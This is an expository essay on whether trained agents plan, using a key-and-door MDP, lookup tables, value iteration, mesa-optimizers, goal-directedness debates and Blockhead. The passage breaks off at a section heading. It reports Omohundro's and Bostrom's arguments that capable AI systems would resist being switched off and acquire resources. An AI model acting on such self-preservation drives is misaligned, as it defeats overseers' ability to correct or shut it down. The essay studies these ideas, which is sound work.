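# Planning in Learned Agents: Lookup Tables, Search and the Ascription of Subgoals

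## Policies, plans and subgoals: the terms and a small example

In the study of decision-making, planning means choosing actions by first working out what they would lead to. A planner uses a model of its surroundings to predict the consequences of possible actions, then compares those consequences. Other systems act without this step. The simplest is a lookup table, which stores an action for each situation. A table and a planner can behave identically, in which case an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which system produced it.

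Two agents must each get through a locked door, and the key is in the next cell to the left. One works out that the door will not open without the key, and goes left to fetch it. The other looks up its present situation in a list, finds the entry "left", and goes left. Both return with the key and go through the door. Most people would say that the first agent sought the key as a subgoal of getting through the door, but it is much less clear whether the second did. The question has some practical importance because, according to a well-known argument, capable AI systems will seek certain subgoals, such as resources and their own survival, almost regardless of what their designers wanted. Designers now produce most such systems by training, and do not know in advance which of the two agents a system will resemble.

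### The vocabulary of decision problems

The usual mathematical form for a problem of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP, whose first component is a set of states. A state, written s, describes the agent's situation fully enough that, given the state and the agent's action, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. The key-and-door problem has two cells: A, on the left, which holds the key, and B, on the right, where the agent starts. The locked door is in the right-hand wall of B. The agent's position alone is not enough to define a state, because what happens when an agent in B moves right depends on whether it has the key. The agent picks up the key on entering A, so it is never in A without it. This leaves three states in which the agent has to choose an action: B without the key, A with the key, and B with the key. A fourth state, beyond the door, ends the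 episode.

An action, written a, is an option available to the agent, here left or right. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In this problem each probability is 0 or 1. Left from B leads to A with the key, and right from A leads back to B with the key. Right from B leads through the door if the agent has the key. Otherwise the door stays shut and the agent stays where it is. The agent also stays where it is if it goes left from A, because there is a wall. The reward r(s, a, s′) is a number attached to a transition, and it represents what the agent is supposed to achieve. Going through the door has a reward of 1, and every other transition, including picking up the key, has a reward of 0.

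A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards on successive steps are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the agent's return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 on the second step and 0.81 on the third.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The value function of a policy, v_π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π. An agent that chooses left or right by a fair coin toss at every step eventually gets through the door, but late, and its value from the starting state is about 0.53. An agent that always moves right has value 0 from the starting state, because it pushes at the locked door forever. If that agent starts in B with the key, however, it does as well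 as any agent could.

This is why an optimal policy is defined as one that no other policy beats in expected discounted reward from any state, not just the starting one. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that uses neither chance nor memory of earlier states. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* include this result in what they call the fundamental theorem of MDPs.

All optimal policies share one value function, v∗, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

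v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v∗(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. There is one such equation for each state. For a finite problem with γ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal.

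### The key and the door, solved

The values are easiest to calculate backwards from the end. In B with the key, moving right gives a reward of 1 immediately. The problem contains a single reward of 1 and any detour only delays it, so the value of this state is 1. In A with the key, moving right gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with value 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Walking into the wall only delays this by a step, so the value of A is 0.9. In B without the key, moving left leads to A and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Pushing at the locked door leaves the agent in the same state one step later, so it is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

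| State | Value of left | Value of right | Optimal value | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B without the key | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | left |
| A with the key | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | right |
| B with the key | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | right |

The figures under "left" are all the same because moving left always ends in A with the key. Without discounting (γ = 1), delay does not reduce an action's value, so both actions in the starting state have the value 1, and an agent that always broke the tie in favour of "right" would stay at the locked door for ever.

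The first and last columns give the optimal policy as a table, with the actions left, right and right. An agent can act from this table alone, even though its three rows do not include the door, the reward or the key's location, A. The table must distinguish states in which the agent has the key from those in which it does not. If it had only one entry for each cell, "left" in B would send the agent back and forth between the cells, and "right" in B would leave it pushing at the door.

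A planner that is given the transition rules and the reward, and looks three steps ahead, chooses the same actions. With two actions available at each step, there are eight possible sequences from the start. Seven earn nothing within three steps. The eighth, left-right-right, passes the door on its third step and earns 0.81, so the planner goes left. Planning again from A, it finds that starting with right-right earns 0.9 and that no other sequence earns more. From B with the key, it finds the door one step away. If the planner looked only two steps ahead, it would find that every sequence from the start earns zero and would have no reason to prefer left.

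Other agents fall between these two and do part of the computation in advance. One could store the optimal value of each state and use its model to look one step ahead. It would choose correctly because the stored values already account for everything beyond that step. Another could store the value of each action in each state (the middle of the table above) and choose the action with the larger value, which would require no model. These agents differ in how much computation they leave for decision time, when the finished agent must act. The pure table leaves only the lookup, and any foresight its entries reflect belongs to the process that filled them in.

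### Instrumental and convergent subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is a state of affairs that an agent seeks because it helps to bring about something else the agent seeks. A final goal is one that it seeks for its own sake. In the key-and-door problem, only the door gives a reward, and A with the key is worth 0.9 only because the door is two steps away. To see the difference, suppose that every step ending in A now gives a reward of 0.2. An agent that stays in A for ever collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + ... = 2, while the door gives only 1, so the optimal policy is to go to A and never leave. In the original problem, where the key is only a means, the optimal agent fetches it once and uses it.

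Having a key would help with any goal that lay on the far side of the door. The idea that AI systems in general will have such broadly useful subgoals goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show a number of "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, protecting the system's goals from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In the conference talk that presented the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a robot that is turned off plays no more chess, that any action allowing this has very low utility by the robot's own standard, and that the robot will therefore act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*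 (2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, you should try to stay on. A 2013 restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, uses the phrase "instrumental subgoals" for the drives that concern resources. Omohundro meant the argument to hold for any architecture, and in the talk he named neural nets, production systems, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. But when he explains why a system would want to make its own goals explicit, he adds the condition that it must be able, at least to some degree, to predict the results of its actions and draw conclusions from the prediction.

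The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and its most quoted form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that achieving certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realise its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, the preservation of one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarises the thesis as the claim that instrumental rationality converges on similar means for a wide range of ends. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also noted that an agent with reliable expert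 advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one without cheap technology may spend more on extra resources than it gains from them.

Bostrom's statement has two parts. The first is that certain things would help with many goals. This holds however the agent works inside, just as the key opens the door for both the table and the planner. The second is that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things, which requires a link between what would help and what the agent does. Bostrom provides that link by defining intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and remarking that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. The link applies directly to a planner, but a table does not recognise reasons, so if its entries lead to the key, some other process must have put them there. Later work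 has tried to prove versions of the claim for optimal policies, with no assumption about how an agent computes them.

### Trained agents

These predictions now mostly concern trained agents, which here means neural networks whose weights a training procedure has adjusted using rewards or examples. Nobody wrote the inner process of such an agent, unlike a table filled in by hand or a programmed planner. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training from examples shifts the weights so that the network becomes more likely to produce the action recorded in each example. In its simplest form, training by reward lets the network act, compares the return with an average of earlier returns, and makes the actions more likely if the return was unusually good.

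In the door example, a network under the second kind of training would at first move more or less at random. Now and then it would happen to go to A, back to B and through the door. Each time, the procedure would strengthen all the moves that came before the reward, including the first step to the left, which brought no reward itself. After enough episodes, the network would go left, right, right. This would not require anyone to solve the Bellman equation, and the training program would not need a model of the door.

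How the network gets from state to action is a separate question. With three states, it could well amount to a lookup. In a larger problem, it might do something like the planner's comparison of sequences, store something like the values of actions, or do something that corresponds to none of these. The designers chose the reward and the shape of the network, but they can't tell from those choices which of these the network does.

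## Planning as computation and planning as behaviour

Whether a trained agent plans depends partly on what "planning" means. If planning is a computation, it is the inner process already described, in which an agent predicts consequences from a model and compares them. If planning is a behaviour, anything plans if it acts as a planner would, in both its usual circumstances and altered ones. Research on the goals of AI systems divides similarly. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) distinguish behavioural approaches, which estimate from observed behaviour how far a system pursues a goal, from mechanistic ones, which look for the goal in the system's internal states. Both views of planning count the agent that looks three steps ahead to the locked door as a planner, but they disagree about the lookup table.

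### Planning as a process

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, use "planning" for any computation that uses a model of an environment to produce or improve a policy for acting in it. The model may list every possible outcome of an action with its probability, or only generate sample outcomes, as a program does when it simulates a dice roll.

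Value iteration is a clear case of planning in this sense. It turns the Bellman equation into a rule for correcting guesses. The program first gives every state the value 0. In each sweep, it replaces every state's value with the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the previous sweep's values. It stops when the values no longer change. For the key and the door, with γ = 0.9, the sweeps go as follows.

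| Sweep | B without the key | A with the key | B with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value of the door spreads backwards by one state per sweep. The fourth sweep changes nothing, so the program picks the best action in each state, prints "left, right, right" and ends.

The program planned, because this process took transition probabilities and rewards as input and produced a policy. The printed list does not meet Sutton and Barto's definition of planning. It maps states to actions and contains no model, and it is itself a policy rather than a process that produces or improves one. Sutton and Barto note that a policy may be a simple lookup table in some cases and an extensive search in others. By their definition, all the planning took place before the list existed, and using the list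 involves no further planning.

They also separate planning by when it happens. In planning at decision time, the program starts afresh in each new state, chooses a single action, and then usually discards the values it has computed. Chess programs that look many moves ahead work like this. Background planning gradually improves a stored policy or stored values for many states, well before the agent needs them.

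One of their examples of background planning is Dyna-Q, an agent that learns to cross a maze of 47 cells. Dyna-Q keeps a table of action values and nearly always takes the action with the largest value in its present cell. After each real step it corrects one value, as ordinary trial-and-error learning does, and records where the step led. These records are its model. It then replays n remembered steps from the model, correcting a value after each. With n = 0 the agent does no planning, and it took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. It took about five episodes with n = 5 and about three with n = 50. All of these agents choose their moves by comparing a few stored numbers, and they end up crossing the maze about equally well. Planning made the table improve much faster, but someone who watched only the finished agents would have trouble telling which of them had planned.

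Evan Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that training might produce a network that itself searches for good plans, which they called a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer under this definition, because the person who designed it did the searching. A table of optimal actions resembles the bottle cap, since its entries score highly on an objective but the table contains neither the objective nor the search.

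The two definitions mostly agree, though not everywhere.

| System | Takes a model and gives a policy or action | Searches internally on an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | yes | yes |
| Look-ahead search at decision time | yes | yes |
| Stored state values with one step of look-ahead | yes, in the simplest form | yes, over single actions |
| Learning by trial and error | no | yes, over the learner's parameters |
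| Stored action values, largest chosen | no | doubtful |
| Table of actions | no | no |

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible settings of a model's parameters. Sutton and Barto do not count trial-and-error learning as planning, because it uses real experience, whereas planning uses experience generated by a model. It is unclear whether an agent that compares the stored numbers 0.81 and 0.729 and goes left is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition sets no minimum size for a search, so the comparison could count as a search over two actions with the stored numbers as the objective. But those numbers already contain the result of all the looking ahead, and if comparing them is search, very little separates an optimizer from a lookup table.

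Search is also not enough to show that a system pursues a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an agent that selects actions whose names begin with the letter A. It may search through its options to find them, but few people would call it goal-directed. One of his readers described a program that searches for good policies by some arbitrary standard, stops when one of its registers happens to hold a certain number, and outputs whatever policy it is considering at that moment. The program searches, but the search has no bearing on which policy it outputs. A computational definition of a planner therefore has to require that the comparison of consequences determines the action.

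### Planning as a pattern in behaviour

The best-known behavioural account of goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. If this predicts the thing's behaviour well, the ascription is justified. In the locked-door example, an observer who supposes that the agent wants to get through and believes that the key is in A will predict left, right, right. This is correct for both the lookup table and the planner. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who favours this approach, points out in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021) that it differs from behaviourism, which avoids ascribing mental states. Dennett ascribes them freely, based on the thing's behaviour and circumstances.

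Many different goals can fit the same behaviour. If every transition in the key-and-door problem had a reward of 0, every policy would be optimal, including the one that fetches the key and the one that pushes at the locked door for ever. An observer who may choose any reward function can therefore describe any agent as optimal. One of Shimi's readers raised this objection, compared it to a theorem on inferring preferences from actions, and concluded that an observer must make a further assumption about the system. Shimi thought the problem could be avoided. The usual remedy is to limit which goals an observer may ascribe. Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature and identified five properties it focuses on. The alignment researcher Mark Xu repeats the list in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021): the space of goals is restricted, ascribing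 the goal helps to explain and predict what the system does, the system adapts to changes in its environment so as to keep pursuing the goal, it considers long-term consequences, and it achieves the goal efficiently.

Restricting the space still leaves many similar goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse running towards a piece of cheese wants that cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still run if it could eat the cheese only later. More generally, it is hard to tell whether a system is directed at a goal, such as winning a tennis match, or at the same goal with a further condition, such as winning within a certain time. An experimenter can sometimes distinguish two such goals by creating a situation in which they require different actions, but each pair needs a new test, and someone has to think of the pair first.

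### The dispute over behavioural twins

Shimi had given the behavioural notion its most uncompromising form in 2020. Goal-directedness, he argued, belongs to a system's behaviour over all environments. Two systems that always behave alike are equally goal-directed, even if one of them runs on a big lookup table and the other has a homunculus inside it, a little person who thinks everything out. His argument went roughly like this:

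1. Researchers want the notion of goal-directedness in order to answer two questions that Shah had raised, namely whether AI systems have to be goal-directed and whether less goal-directed ones would be safer. The notion should therefore help to predict a system's safety and competitiveness.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does.
3. Different degrees of goal-directedness go with different degrees of safety and competitiveness.
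4. Two systems with the same behaviour are equally safe and competitive (by 2), and so equally goal-directed (by 3).

Let b stand for a system's complete behaviour, g for its goal-directedness and p for its safety and competitiveness. Under the second premise, p is a function of b. Under the third, p = f(g), where f never gives the same result for two different values of g. Two systems with the same b therefore have the same p, and hence the same g. The argument is valid, and its conclusion depends mostly on the third premise.

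Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disputed that premise with an analogy. We want to know whether a person is angry partly because it helps us judge whether they are safe to be near. Yet two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for instance because one is tired and goes to bed. Safety likewise depends on goal-directedness and on other things, so p = f(g, x), where x stands for everything else that matters, and two systems can have the same p with different values of g. Ngo added that a purely behavioural definition of anger would also fail because people can fantasise about violence without acting on it, or pretend to be angry when they are not. After rereading his own argument, Shimi agreed that it probably failed, but he still wanted to call two systems with the same behaviour equally goal-directed.

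John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, found a different gap in the logic. Even if safety depends only on behaviour, and goal-directedness helps to predict safety, goal-directedness need not depend only on behaviour. It could instead be one of the causes of behaviour. Similarly, whether a patient should stay in bed may depend only on the symptoms, and knowing about an infection helps to predict whether the patient should, but the infection itself is a cause of those symptoms. Wentworth thought that goals likewise cause behaviour. He also remarked that a system could be dangerous without being goal-directed if, like nuclear weapons, it made large and irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them. He thought the main reason to want a concept of goal-directedness was that humans have goals, and "what humans want" has to mean something before anyone can build a system that does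 it. He was open to a behavioural definition, but said that these arguments gave it no significant support.

Shimi accepted all of Wentworth's criticisms of the argument except the point about humans, which he partly accepted later in the exchange. But Wentworth's objection does not refute the behavioural thesis as a proposal about how to use a word. A cause can leave traces in all of its effects, and someone who knew how a system would behave in every possible situation might have all the possible evidence about its goals. Refuting the thesis itself would require two systems that behave alike in every situation but clearly differ in their goals.

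Ngo doubted that it was worth considering two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think in substantially different ways, because he could not see how anyone would build them. An infinite lookup table could reproduce another system's behaviour in theory, but he thought arguments from infinite tables often misled people about finite systems. He argued by comparison that someone building a rocket would not give up the concept of length on hearing that the engine and a door handle have the same length at the speed of light, because they still need to know that the engine is longer.

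His own example of inner differences that matter was AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. The full program searches through many possible continuations, but one of its networks also plays well without search. An observer might have difficulty telling the two apart from their moves, but knowing which one searches would help the observer predict what each will do in new positions.

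### Two players of tic-tac-toe

Shah's essay has the clearest test case, two agents that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm. It searches every legal sequence of moves from the current position to the end of the game, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Then it works backwards, passing up the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, and makes the move with the highest score. The other agent looks up its move in a table that covers every position, and it plays exactly as the first one does.

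If the winning rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player's procedure changes only in that the scores 1 and −1 at the ends of games are swapped, and it plays the new game optimally too. The table keeps its old entries, so when it has two marks in a line and the third square is free, it completes the line and loses. Shah concludes that the minimax agent looks as if it is trying to win and the table does not. For him, the point of saying that an agent pursues a goal is to predict what it will do in novel circumstances.

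If planning is defined as computation, the minimax player plans and the table does not, even before the rule changes. The minimax player has a model (the rules, with the assumption that the opponent also plays well), an explicit objective and a search, and the table has none of them. Defining planning as behaviour leads to the same classification if altered situations count, because the two players behave differently under the reversed rule. If only ordinary games counted, both would be planners. Shah's case is therefore an argument against judging an agent only by the situations it has met, but not against Shimi's thesis, which concerns behaviour in all situations.

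But a planner can also fail this test if its model is outdated. Shah's minimax player takes the rules of the game as part of its input, so it receives the new rule. A minimax player with the old rule fixed in its program would go on completing lines and lose just as the table does, although it plans before every move. Sutton and Barto report a similar failure. In one of their mazes, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps while the old path remained usable, and Dyna-Q never took it. Its model contained no shortcut, so the more it planned, the less likely it became to find one. A fair behavioural test therefore has to compare the agent with a planner that has the same information.

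A larger table can also pass the test. Suppose each entry gives a move for a combination of position and rule in force. The rule is then part of the state, as having the key was in the door problem, and a table with twice as many rows plays both games perfectly. It would fail on a third rule until someone added rows for that rule. For any finite list of tests, a large enough table passes all of them.

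"The same behaviour" can thus mean the same behaviour in the situations somebody has observed or in every possible situation, and much of the argument between Shimi and his critics comes from switching between these meanings. Xu wrote that a maze-solver might use either good heuristics or a systematic search and still show the same behaviour. Shimi answered that the two would match only in the environments used for training and testing, not in all situations. Ngo's remarks about AlphaGo also concern observed behaviour. On this reading, the two sides agree about nearly everything practical, including that matching behaviour in past tests is weak evidence of matching behaviour elsewhere, and that information about an agent's internal structure helps to predict what it will do there. Shimi had said in 2020 that internal structure is usually all one has to go on, and in his 2021 essay he called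 studying it probably the only tractable way to find out what a system will do. He also described his earlier ideas as confused, and said the main crux was whether anyone can precisely define the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems show.

Some pairs of agents still agree in every situation, which is common in small problems. The table and the planner at the locked door agree in all three of the problem's states. Ngo's doubts about such pairs concern general intelligence, so they do not apply here. Planning as computation and planning as behaviour give different answers in this case, and further observation of the agents' choices could not decide between them.

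The answers still differ in what they imply about changes to the agent itself. Suppose an engineer sets the planner's reward for steps ending in A to 0.2, as in the earlier variant of the problem. The planner will go to A and, each time it plans again, put off leaving for another step. The table contains no reward to change. The engineer could get the same behaviour by rewriting its entry for A, but would first have to work out which entry to rewrite. Shimi's "all environments" does not obviously include this kind of change. If it does, the two agents are not behaviourally identical, and the behavioural notion of planning comes very close to the computational one.

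### Blockhead

Philosophers had a similar argument about intelligence, which began with the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, mentioned in 1956 that a lookup table might pass, and the philosopher Ned Block worked out the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In Block's version, programmers list all possible one-hour conversations and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary, sensible person talking. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and types its next line, so it has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types. Later writers called the machine Blockhead.

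Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, although its answers are as good as a person's. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He was arguing against philosophers who held that inner differences don't matter to intelligence unless they affect what a system does or would do in other circumstances. Shimi's thesis about goals has the same form, and Block's example is a harder case for it than Shah's, because the tic-tac-toe table fails as soon as the rule changes, while Blockhead covers every possible remark for the length of the test, including questions about games with altered rules.

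In a 2005 reply to Block, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. He compared Blockhead to a man who recites romantic poetry to a woman while someone else whispers him the lines, since it only gives the answers its programmers have told it to give. The comparison is apt, but it seems to concede a good deal to Block. The woman hears the same words whether or not anyone is whispering. The man's performance is unimpressive because of where the words come from, which is a fact about how he produces them.

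A second reply is that the list of conversations would be far too long for anyone to store, so a machine that passes the test in the real world is not Blockhead. This defends the test as evidence of intelligence, but Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be conceivable. The time limit gives a defender of behaviour a stronger reply. Blockhead can say nothing after the hour is up, while a person can go on, so the two behave alike only within the test. But someone who relies on this would have to say that the machine lacks intelligence during the first hour because of what it would fail to do in the second.

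One can also accept the consequence and call the machine intelligent. Block's opponents were inclined to do this with another of his cases, a body run by a crowd of little people. They said that if a best friend turned out to be run this way, that would be no reason to think him unintelligent.

These replies have less force when the question is about planning. Block has to rely on the reader's sense that a machine which only retrieves answers is not intelligent, and some readers do not share it. "Planning", like "sorting" or "adding up", is much more clearly a word for a process than "intelligence" is. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play its first ten moves without considering any alternative, and nobody who knew this would say that the player had planned those moves at the board, however good they were. Goals are less clear-cut. One might well say, without contradiction,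 that the lookup table at the locked door is directed at getting through the door but does no planning.

### Where the table came from

A perfect lookup table is so unlikely that its existence needs explaining. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on consciousness, centres its treatment of lookup tables on this point. A GLUT is a Giant Lookup Table, here one that holds all the inputs and outputs of a human brain, so that a body it controlled would talk about its inner life without having one. GAZP stands for the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, where a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person without being conscious. Yudkowsky takes the table to be a decisive counterexample to the idea that consciousness is simply a pattern of inputs and outputs, but he then asks how the table came to have exactly those entries. *Seq Rerun GAZP vs GLUT*, a page for rereading the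 essay, calls this "follow-the-improbability". Something has to work out what a particular person would say in every situation before the table can be filled in, and the consciousness that the table lacks may lie in that process.

A reader of Shah's essay applied the idea to tic-tac-toe, suggesting that goal-directed behaviour was involved in creating the table, or even just in specifying it. Shah agreed that some goal or specification picks out this behaviour from the large space of possible behaviours, and added that the goal need not be inside the AI system or be long-term. This fits a qualification in the essay that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because it looks at some other agent.

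If value iteration filled in the table for the locked door, the planning happened in the program that wrote the table. But the agent may instead have learned the same three entries by trial and error. Sutton and Barto call it a striking feature of such learning that it can achieve the effects of looking ahead with no model of the opponent and no explicit search over future states and actions. The table could also have been found by exhaustive testing. Three states with two actions each allow eight tables, and only one takes the agent from its starting point through the door. A person could run all eight and keep the one that works, without ever predicting the result of a move. Both procedures search and are optimizers in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but neither is planning in Sutton and Barto's sense. A good table is unlikely to arise by chance, so tracing its origin should lead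 to some process of selection, but that process need not be a planner.

The right table could also arise by chance. Three coin tosses produce it one time in eight. One of Yudkowsky's readers applied the same idea to a simulation of so many universes that every possible table occurs in one of them. The right table would then exist although nobody had computed its entries. But anyone who wanted to use it would have to find it among the wrong ones, which takes a test or a calculation. The phrase "or even just in specifying it" covers this case.

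None of these histories changes what the table does when an agent consults it. Two identical tables, one computed and one produced by luck, give the same actions in every state and fail in the same way if the door moves. The table then stays as it is unless the program that computed it is still running and can compute a new one, in which case it makes sense to treat the program and the table together as a planner.

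### A machine that emulates another kind of machine

Xu compares the question to one from the theory of computation, where the same ambiguity arises and the facts are not in dispute. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state.

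Suppose an automaton should accept only those strings of 0s and 1s in which the third symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with four states. It stays in the first state, and at every 1 it may also branch into a path that counts two more symbols and ends in the accepting state. A deterministic automaton cannot branch, so it needs eight states to keep track of the last three symbols. If the 1 must be tenth from the end, the numbers are 11 and 1,024. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent can be exponentially larger.

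A machine can therefore be nondeterministic in two senses. Xu calls it mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions branch, and behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of what it accepts. The machine with 1,024 states is nondeterministic in behaviour but deterministic in mechanism. By the same reasoning, a table that matches a planner everywhere can be a planner in behaviour and a lookup device in mechanism.

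Shimi's small objection to the comparison was that he did not see how a real machine could implement nondeterminism. A program can get around this by keeping a list of all the states the branching automaton might be in and updating the list after each symbol. It then calculates, step by step and only for the string it is given, what the large deterministic machine has stored for all strings. This brings the comparison closer to the case of agents, where a planner calculates an action at decision time for its current state, while the table already stores the actions for all states.

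Xu's behavioural criterion depends on which of two descriptions is simpler, and so on the descriptions available to the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard argue from this kind of dependence that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself. Something like this seems right for planning as behaviour. It is less convincing for planning as computation, at least where someone can read the program, since they can see without choosing a stance that value iteration uses a model and that the list it prints contains none. With a trained network, the difficulty is instead that nobody wrote the process down in a form that people can read.

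Xu's simplicity criterion also makes planning in behaviour a matter of degree. The table for the locked door has only three entries. Describing the same agent as one that wants to get through the door takes longer than listing them, because the description has to mention the door, the key, both cells and the effects of the moves. There is therefore little reason to call this table a planner, even in behaviour. For a table that played chess perfectly, the description in terms of a goal would be far shorter, since the rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a few pages, while the table would need a row for every position that can arise.

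## Whether an optimal policy can be written as a table

A perfect table for chess exists mathematically, though nobody could write it out. Such a table also exists for every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 because, according to the fundamental theorem in *MDP Basics*, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The theorem does not limit the table's length, and since the 1980s computer scientists have argued about whether anything much shorter could serve the same purpose.

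### Why one action per state is enough

The proof uses the sweeps of value iteration, which correct guesses at the values by means of the Bellman equation. Take two lists of guesses, v and w, that differ by at most d in any state. After one sweep they differ by at most γd. This is because the guess about the next state enters the calculation multiplied by γ, and neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can widen a gap. If T stands for one sweep, then

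maxₛ |Tv(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |v(s) − w(s)|

Two different lists therefore cannot both satisfy the Bellman equation, because a sweep would have to bring them closer together while leaving each unchanged. By the same inequality, sweeps from any starting guesses converge, so some list, v∗, does satisfy the equation. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps remove more than 99 per cent of the error in the first guesses.

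Now write down, for each state, an action with the highest value according to v∗. No policy earns more than this table, not even one that remembers everything and tosses coins. Whatever such a policy does in the present state, its expected reward plus γ times the expected v∗ of the next state comes to at most v∗ of the present state, because v∗ is the maximum over all actions. Weight these inequalities by the discount and add them up over the first n steps. The values in the middle cancel, which leaves

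E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ] + γⁿ E[v∗(Sₙ)] ≤ v∗(s)

where s is the starting state, Sₙ is the state after n steps, and E stands for the expected value. As n grows, the term with γⁿ vanishes and the first term becomes the policy's whole expected return, which therefore cannot exceed v∗(s). The table picks a maximising action every time, so in its case each inequality is an equation and its return is exactly v∗(s).

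The proof requires γ below 1 so that the last term vanishes. With γ = 1, that term stays at 1 for the agent that breaks ties in favour of "right" and never leaves the locked door.

### Deadlines and hidden facts

The theorem assumes that the state includes everything relevant to choosing an action, which can include the number of steps remaining. For example, the variant of the door problem in which every step ending in A brings 0.2 could have no discount and end after ten steps. An agent in A with the key should then stay there, collecting 0.2 per step, until two steps remain, and then go right twice to collect the 1 for the door. Because the best action in A changes with time, the table needs a row for each combination of state and steps remaining, or up to 30 rows instead of three.

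Hidden information can lengthen the table much more. Suppose the agent can see which cell it is in but not whether it has the key. One row per cell is then too few, but a table with one row per history of observations works: after seeing only B, go left; after B and then A, go right; after B, A and then B, go right. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2ᵗ possible histories of t observations, or more than a million at t = 20.

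An agent can often replace the history with a belief, which here means a probability for each state given everything observed so far. Treating beliefs as states turns the problem back into an MDP, but one with infinitely many possible states, so the theorem for finite problems does not apply directly.

Listing beliefs instead of histories sometimes makes the table far shorter. Suppose the key is equally likely to be to the agent's left or right. On each step the agent may read a detector, which points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time, or walk to one side, which ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the key is there and 0 if not. Each reading multiplies the odds on the side it points to by 0.8/0.2 = 4. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to keep reading until one side is three readings ahead, when the odds are 64 to 1, and then walk there. A table of beliefs needs only seven rows,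 one for each lead from three on the left to three on the right. No finite table of histories would cover every case, because the lead can stay below three for any number of readings. In other problems, every history produces a different belief, so the table of beliefs is as long as the table of histories.

### The length of the table in three games

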